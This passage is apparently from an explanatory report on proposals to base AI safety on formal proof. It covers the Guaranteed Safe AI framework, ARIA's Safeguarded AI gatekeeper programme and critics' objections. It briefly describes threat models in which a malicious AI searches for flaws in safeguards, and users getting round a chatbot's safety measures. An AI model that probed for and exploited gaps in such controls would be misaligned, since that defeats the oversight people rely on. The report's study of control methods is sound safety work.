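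Permissions help most when the danger is in an action, such as a payment, a deletion or a message to a stranger. They are least useful against dangerous text, since a chatbot with no tools satisfies every rule about tool calls and can still give dangerous advice.

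## Proposals to base AI safety on proof, and their critics

Verified libraries and permission gates limit what an AI system can do to other software, but not what happens after a person follows its advice or a machine carries out its plan. Some researchers want proofs that cover those consequences too, and would require such a proof before anyone deploys the most powerful systems.

The most detailed proposal is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI. The paper argues that tests alone cannot justify enough confidence that an AI system is safe. For example, testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got round its safety measures within a day.

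### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal adds three components to an AI system: a world model, a specification of which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier's guarantee can be a proof that no violation ever happens in the model, or an upper limit on the probability of one. Dalrymple and colleagues grade the ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

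| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Intuitions of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned models of cause and effect, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standardised tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten, for a few simple properties | Test templates with random details |
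| 4 | Models proved to be faithful simplifications of physical laws | Logic, with neural networks for some human concepts | Fuzzing from the outside |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI and all audited by people | Fuzzing guided by the AI's internal states |
| 6 | – | Handwritten, for comprehensive properties | Search that would eventually cover every input |
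| 7 | – | Everything people want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7, with known coverage after a finite time |
| 9 | – | – | Sound limit on the probability of failure, including proof that it is zero |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They consider a verifier strong enough only at level 8 or above. A specification that uses a second network to recognise stop signs, like the one discussed earlier, is at level 4. A high level on one of the three scales cannot make up for a low level on another. For example, a level 9 proof about a level 1 simulator shows only that the AI is safe inside the simulator.

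### From a model of disease to a DNA certificate

One of their eight examples concerns DNA synthesisers, machines that build DNA molecules to order. Somebody could use one to make a dangerous virus. The proposal leaves many details open, but a guaranteed safe synthesiser would work roughly like this:

1. The world model relates the structure of a molecule to the diseases it could cause.
2. The specification sets a limit on the risk of harm, say one in a billion per order. It also requires the system to accept sequences that are useful for medicine.
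3. An AI receives an order and looks for a proof that, in the world model, the risk is below the limit.
4. The synthesiser checks the proof and makes the DNA only if the proof is valid.

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes the same kind of check, built into tamper-resistant hardware so that the machine could not run without a valid proof.

The hard part is step 1, because nobody has a model that predicts the effects of an arbitrary piece of DNA. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a much easier goal, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. Its specification could be:

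for every order s, if s contains a sequence on the list, the machine does not make s

This property needs no model of the human body. It is similar to the rule for the email gate, and engineers could use existing methods to prove that the synthesiser's software satisfies it. But it protects against much less. Most of a protein's building blocks have several three-letter codes in DNA, so an attacker could rewrite a listed gene and still get the same protein. A better rule would compare proteins instead of DNA letters, but it would still miss a new, unlisted pathogen, or a known one ordered in short pieces from several companies.

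### The argument that only proof is enough

Tegmark and Omohundro go further and claim that proof is the only path to AI that people can control. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which every statement that is true in all models of some axioms has a proof from those axioms. They reason that, because real computers have a finite number of states, there must be some way to violate any safety property that has no proof. A sufficiently powerful AI may find that way, and a malicious one would use it.

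Checking every case would, in principle, prove or refute a safety property of a fully described finite machine. If every case passes, the list of checks is a proof, and any case that fails is a counterexample. But the proof may be far too long for anyone to find or store. A language model with 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts could satisfy a safety property that has no proof of manageable length.

The inference that an attacker will find any flaw that exists is weaker. Every encrypted file has a key that opens it, but the file is safe because an attacker would have to try an astronomical number of keys. Security proofs in cryptography usually assume that some mathematical problem is hard to solve and show that breaking the system would be at least as hard. So even software can be protected without the kind of proof Tegmark and Omohundro describe. They are right, though, that a low average failure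 rate offers little protection against an adversary who searches for the rare failures.

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan also avoids the difficulty of verifying large neural networks, because the systems they would deploy are mostly not neural networks. AI would discover useful algorithms by learning, then rewrite them as ordinary code that carries its own proof. Hardware would run only code with such a proof. People would write the specifications with AI's help, and no AI would write the proof checker. Tegmark and Omohundro expect little loss of performance, since they think the advantage of neural networks is in how they learn rather than how they run.

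### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and is due to finish at the end of 2027. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", a system that would let an AI act in a domain such as an energy network only when its output came with a valid certificate. In April 2025, the University of Oxford announced that nine teams would work on safety-critical applications (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*).

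In November 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning for the programme and moved the money into tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway.

The programme then dropped its planned second phase of physical applications. It had aimed to show that a gatekeeper is much safer than giving people a general-purpose chatbot. According to *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's revised plan of May 2026, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper gives no protection against someone who can run an equally capable model without it. Nora Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In the revised plan, Ammann considers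 timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

The new awards are worth £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. Each team will use AI to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, in eight-week sprints, while a separate team attacks the results. ARIA had not announced the winners of the first round as of early December 2026, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, is a good precedent. Its verified software withstood sustained attacks on real vehicles, including a helicopter with people on board.

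The results so far are mostly theory and preparation. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists at least eleven theory projects as active and seven as closed. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes the interviewees described. The results do not yet include an AI system operating in the physical world with the promised guarantee.

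Some of the theory concerns certificates that could make such a guarantee possible. One such certificate, a Lyapunov function, assigns each state of a system a number that never increases as the system runs. If the number is higher in every unsafe state than at the start, the system never becomes unsafe. Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, two of the funded researchers, published a paper in April 2026 on combining such functions for systems made of several parts.

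Another project studies supermartingales, a version for systems with random behaviour, in which the number is never negative and never increases on average. If it starts at 1 and is at least 1,000 in every unsafe state, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1 in 1,000, however long the system runs. If the chance were 1 in 500, the average would eventually be close to 2 or more, but it can't rise above 1. A neural network can learn to compute this number, and a verifier then has to check only what happens in a single step. As with the car in the crosswind, the guarantee applies to the modelled system.

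### Models of biology and society

Critics object that strong guarantees need a detailed and correct world model, and that nobody has one for the dangers people worry about most. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple bacterium. Modelling how a virus affects a human body could require simulating trillions of much more complicated cells over years. Disinformation may be even harder to model, because even a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown in the wrong context, and the harm a message does depends on who reads it and what they already believe.

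Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can specify a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting what people will do. The verifier then has to prove safety for all of them. For example, a model for a self-driving car could allow pedestrians to run in any direction at up to 5 metres per second. That limit probably holds for nearly everyone.

The drawback is that the car must be ready for all those behaviours. Suppose its brakes reduce its speed by 5 metres per second every second, and a pedestrian standing ahead, 2 metres from its lane, could enter the lane in 0.4 seconds. To be sure of stopping by then, the car must drive no faster than 2 metres per second, or about 7 kilometres per hour. Few people would buy a car that slowed to jogging speed beside every busy pavement. Engineers could assume that pedestrians rarely jump into the road, but then they need evidence about how people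 behave.

This approach fails almost completely for a chatbot. A reader could do nearly anything after reading an answer, so under a model that allows for every reaction, silence would be the only safe output. A DNA synthesiser falls in between. Restricting it to an approved list of sequences requires no model of the body, but researchers couldn't use it to make anything new.

A second reply is that the guarantee can take errors in the model into account. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

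(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 1/10,000 and 1,000 steps, this is about 90%. But a car that makes ten decisions a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour, and the guarantee falls below 3%. The real probability of safety may be much higher, since most errors in a model do no harm. But a 99% guarantee for an hour would require an ε of about one in 3.6 million, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish that for a model of human behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest certifying a system for a limited period and then checking it again, which keeps n small.

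They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, the world must be predictable enough for sufficiently accurate models. This doesn't seem to follow, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, whereas a safety proof has to cover every plan. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that no person can audit.

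Doubts about physics are less serious. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who worried that a safety proof might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. This answer is convincing but limited because, as they acknowledge, no one can tell from the laws of physics whether a molecule is poisonous without detailed information about human cells.

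Defenders of the approach can also start with well-understood domains. An electricity grid, for example, has known equations and instruments that measure its voltages and flows. Engineers already use imperfect models successfully elsewhere. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later brought the rate below 0.4%. This is a good reason to build guaranteed controllers for grids, but weak evidence about dangerous AI, which could search for weaknesses in a safeguard in a way that wind doesn't search for weaknesses in a bridge.

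### Has the problem only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a tool that about a million developers use to test general properties of their programs. He likes formal verification but thinks its supporters claim too much. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objects in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that Dalrymple and colleagues haven't solved the safety problem, only "moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather put that effort into threat modelling, which means working out what could go wrong, who might cause it and what would stop them.

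Dalrymple and colleagues answer a similar objection by pointing out that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. A regulator can challenge a written assumption about sensor errors more easily than one that engineers never stated. A written threat model has this advantage too, but a proof also rules out every attack in the class the engineers have described, including those that nobody thought to try.

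So the two methods do different jobs. Threat modelling could reveal that the agent can also leak secrets through web addresses, which no proof about the email gate would uncover. The proof ensures that the gate itself has no exceptions. ARIA requires its cybersecurity teams to provide clearly stated threat models alongside their proofs. Hatfield-Dodds's preference makes most sense when skilled people are scarce and a proof would take months of their time.

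He also objects that the weights of even a small language model are far beyond what verifiers can handle, and that a proof is irrelevant if it treats the computer's rounded numbers as real numbers. The usual reply is that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be verifiable. That works for ordinary software or a controller with a few thousand weights, but nobody has shown that it works for a system as capable as a large language model.

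Tegmark and Omohundro would replace the network with verified code. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes such code wherever it performs well, but doubts that it can compete at the tasks machine learning does best. People would keep using neural networks for those tasks, so the networks' risks would remain. He also thinks that offering AI only as a tool that answers questions is unstable, because a user can turn the tool into an agent with a short loop of code that repeatedly queries it for the best next action and has a robot carry that action out.

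### Whether a proof describes this machine

A buyer who has checked a proof about a DNA synthesiser still doesn't know whether the machine they received is the one the proof describes. The manufacturer may have used a different chip, or someone may have altered the machine in transit. The problem is worse with a chatbot, because the user sees only text sent over the internet and can't tell which model produced it.

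Dalrymple and colleagues hope that proofs will help parties who distrust each other, such as rival states, make agreements about AI. They compare such agreements to nuclear treaties, which depend on each side being able to check the other. But nuclear inspectors visit sites and examine equipment, and a mathematical certificate doesn't replace such inspections.

A secure chip can help by cryptographically signing a statement about which program it is running, and sensors can erase the chip's keys if someone opens the case. The buyer then has to trust the chip and its maker. Ammann lists the problem among those the programme still has to solve. ARIA's *Opportunity seeds* describes eleven early projects on verifying physical objects, including one on markers printed deep inside a component to prove where it came from. Each project can initially receive up to £500,000.

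### What cheap proofs have changed

When critics raised these objections in 2024, proofs about software were slow and expensive. Some of the critics expected AI to help with proving, but they saw little sign that it would soon help much with modelling and specification, which they considered harder. AI now does help with proving. Claude's proofs for 239 entry points in open-source libraries took a few weeks, and ARIA is paying for security software on the assumption that AI will do most of the proving. Companies have also begun to advertise proof as a way to make AI safe. Knight (2026), in *Why math proofs are becoming essential as AI attacks speed up*, reports that Amazon's security chief, Steve Schmidt, claims proofs from a product called AWS Greenlight can verify how AI agents behave during an attack.

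Proofs now take less work to produce, which weakens the objection that verification takes too much effort, at least for software with a clear specification. It also weakens Hatfield-Dodds's case for putting the effort elsewhere, because proofs take less time away from threat modelling. Certifiers that account for rounding partly answer his point about it, but they work only for small networks and fail in 16-bit arithmetic.

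AI has done much less for the verification of large networks. It can improve the verifiers, but it cannot prove a property that the network lacks, and worst-case problems remain hard however much labour AI supplies. Progress in AI has also barely weakened the objections about biology, society and human concepts. An AI can write a world model in an afternoon, but somebody still has to find out whether the model is true, often through experiments that take as long as they ever did. In Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, the programme's own director agrees that a proof is only as strong as its specification and assumptions, and that getting those right for a real system remains hard.

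ARIA's change of direction fits this pattern. It moved from power grids and clinical trials to software, where engineers wrote the system being modelled and can read its rules. However, ARIA gave speed and urgency as its reasons, not the difficulty of modelling.

### Proof in aircraft certification

A more modest approach, taken from aviation, is to use proofs as one part of a larger safety argument. Safety engineers often organise such an argument as a fault tree, which traces an accident back to combinations of failures. Suppose an aircraft has two sensors, each of which fails on one flight in 1,000, and only a double failure is dangerous. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail on one flight in a million. If 1% of each sensor's failures have a cause that disables both, such as ice, both fail on about one flight in 90,000. A proof can show that the software responds correctly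 when one sensor fails, but showing that ice is rare requires test data.

Under DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, developers write down requirements, trace the code to them and test the result. A supplement from 2011, DO-333, lets them replace some of the reviews and tests with formal proofs. They must justify the method's soundness and every assumption behind it, and they must still test the program on the actual hardware. A proof therefore counts toward meeting the standard but is not treated as evidence that the aircraft is safe.

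Neural networks fit this process badly, because no written requirement corresponds to a particular weight. Under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning, applicants instead define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and show that the network's performance carries over from the data to real use. They can use formal methods to support claims about properties such as robustness. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them, and leaves more autonomous ones for later.

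Security guidance is moving towards supervision after release. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, announced a proof that extends Gödel's incompleteness reasoning to AI, and presented it as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. Engineers must repeat a proof about particular weights whenever the weights change, which makes frequent updates awkward, but they don't have to repeat a proof about a permission gate.
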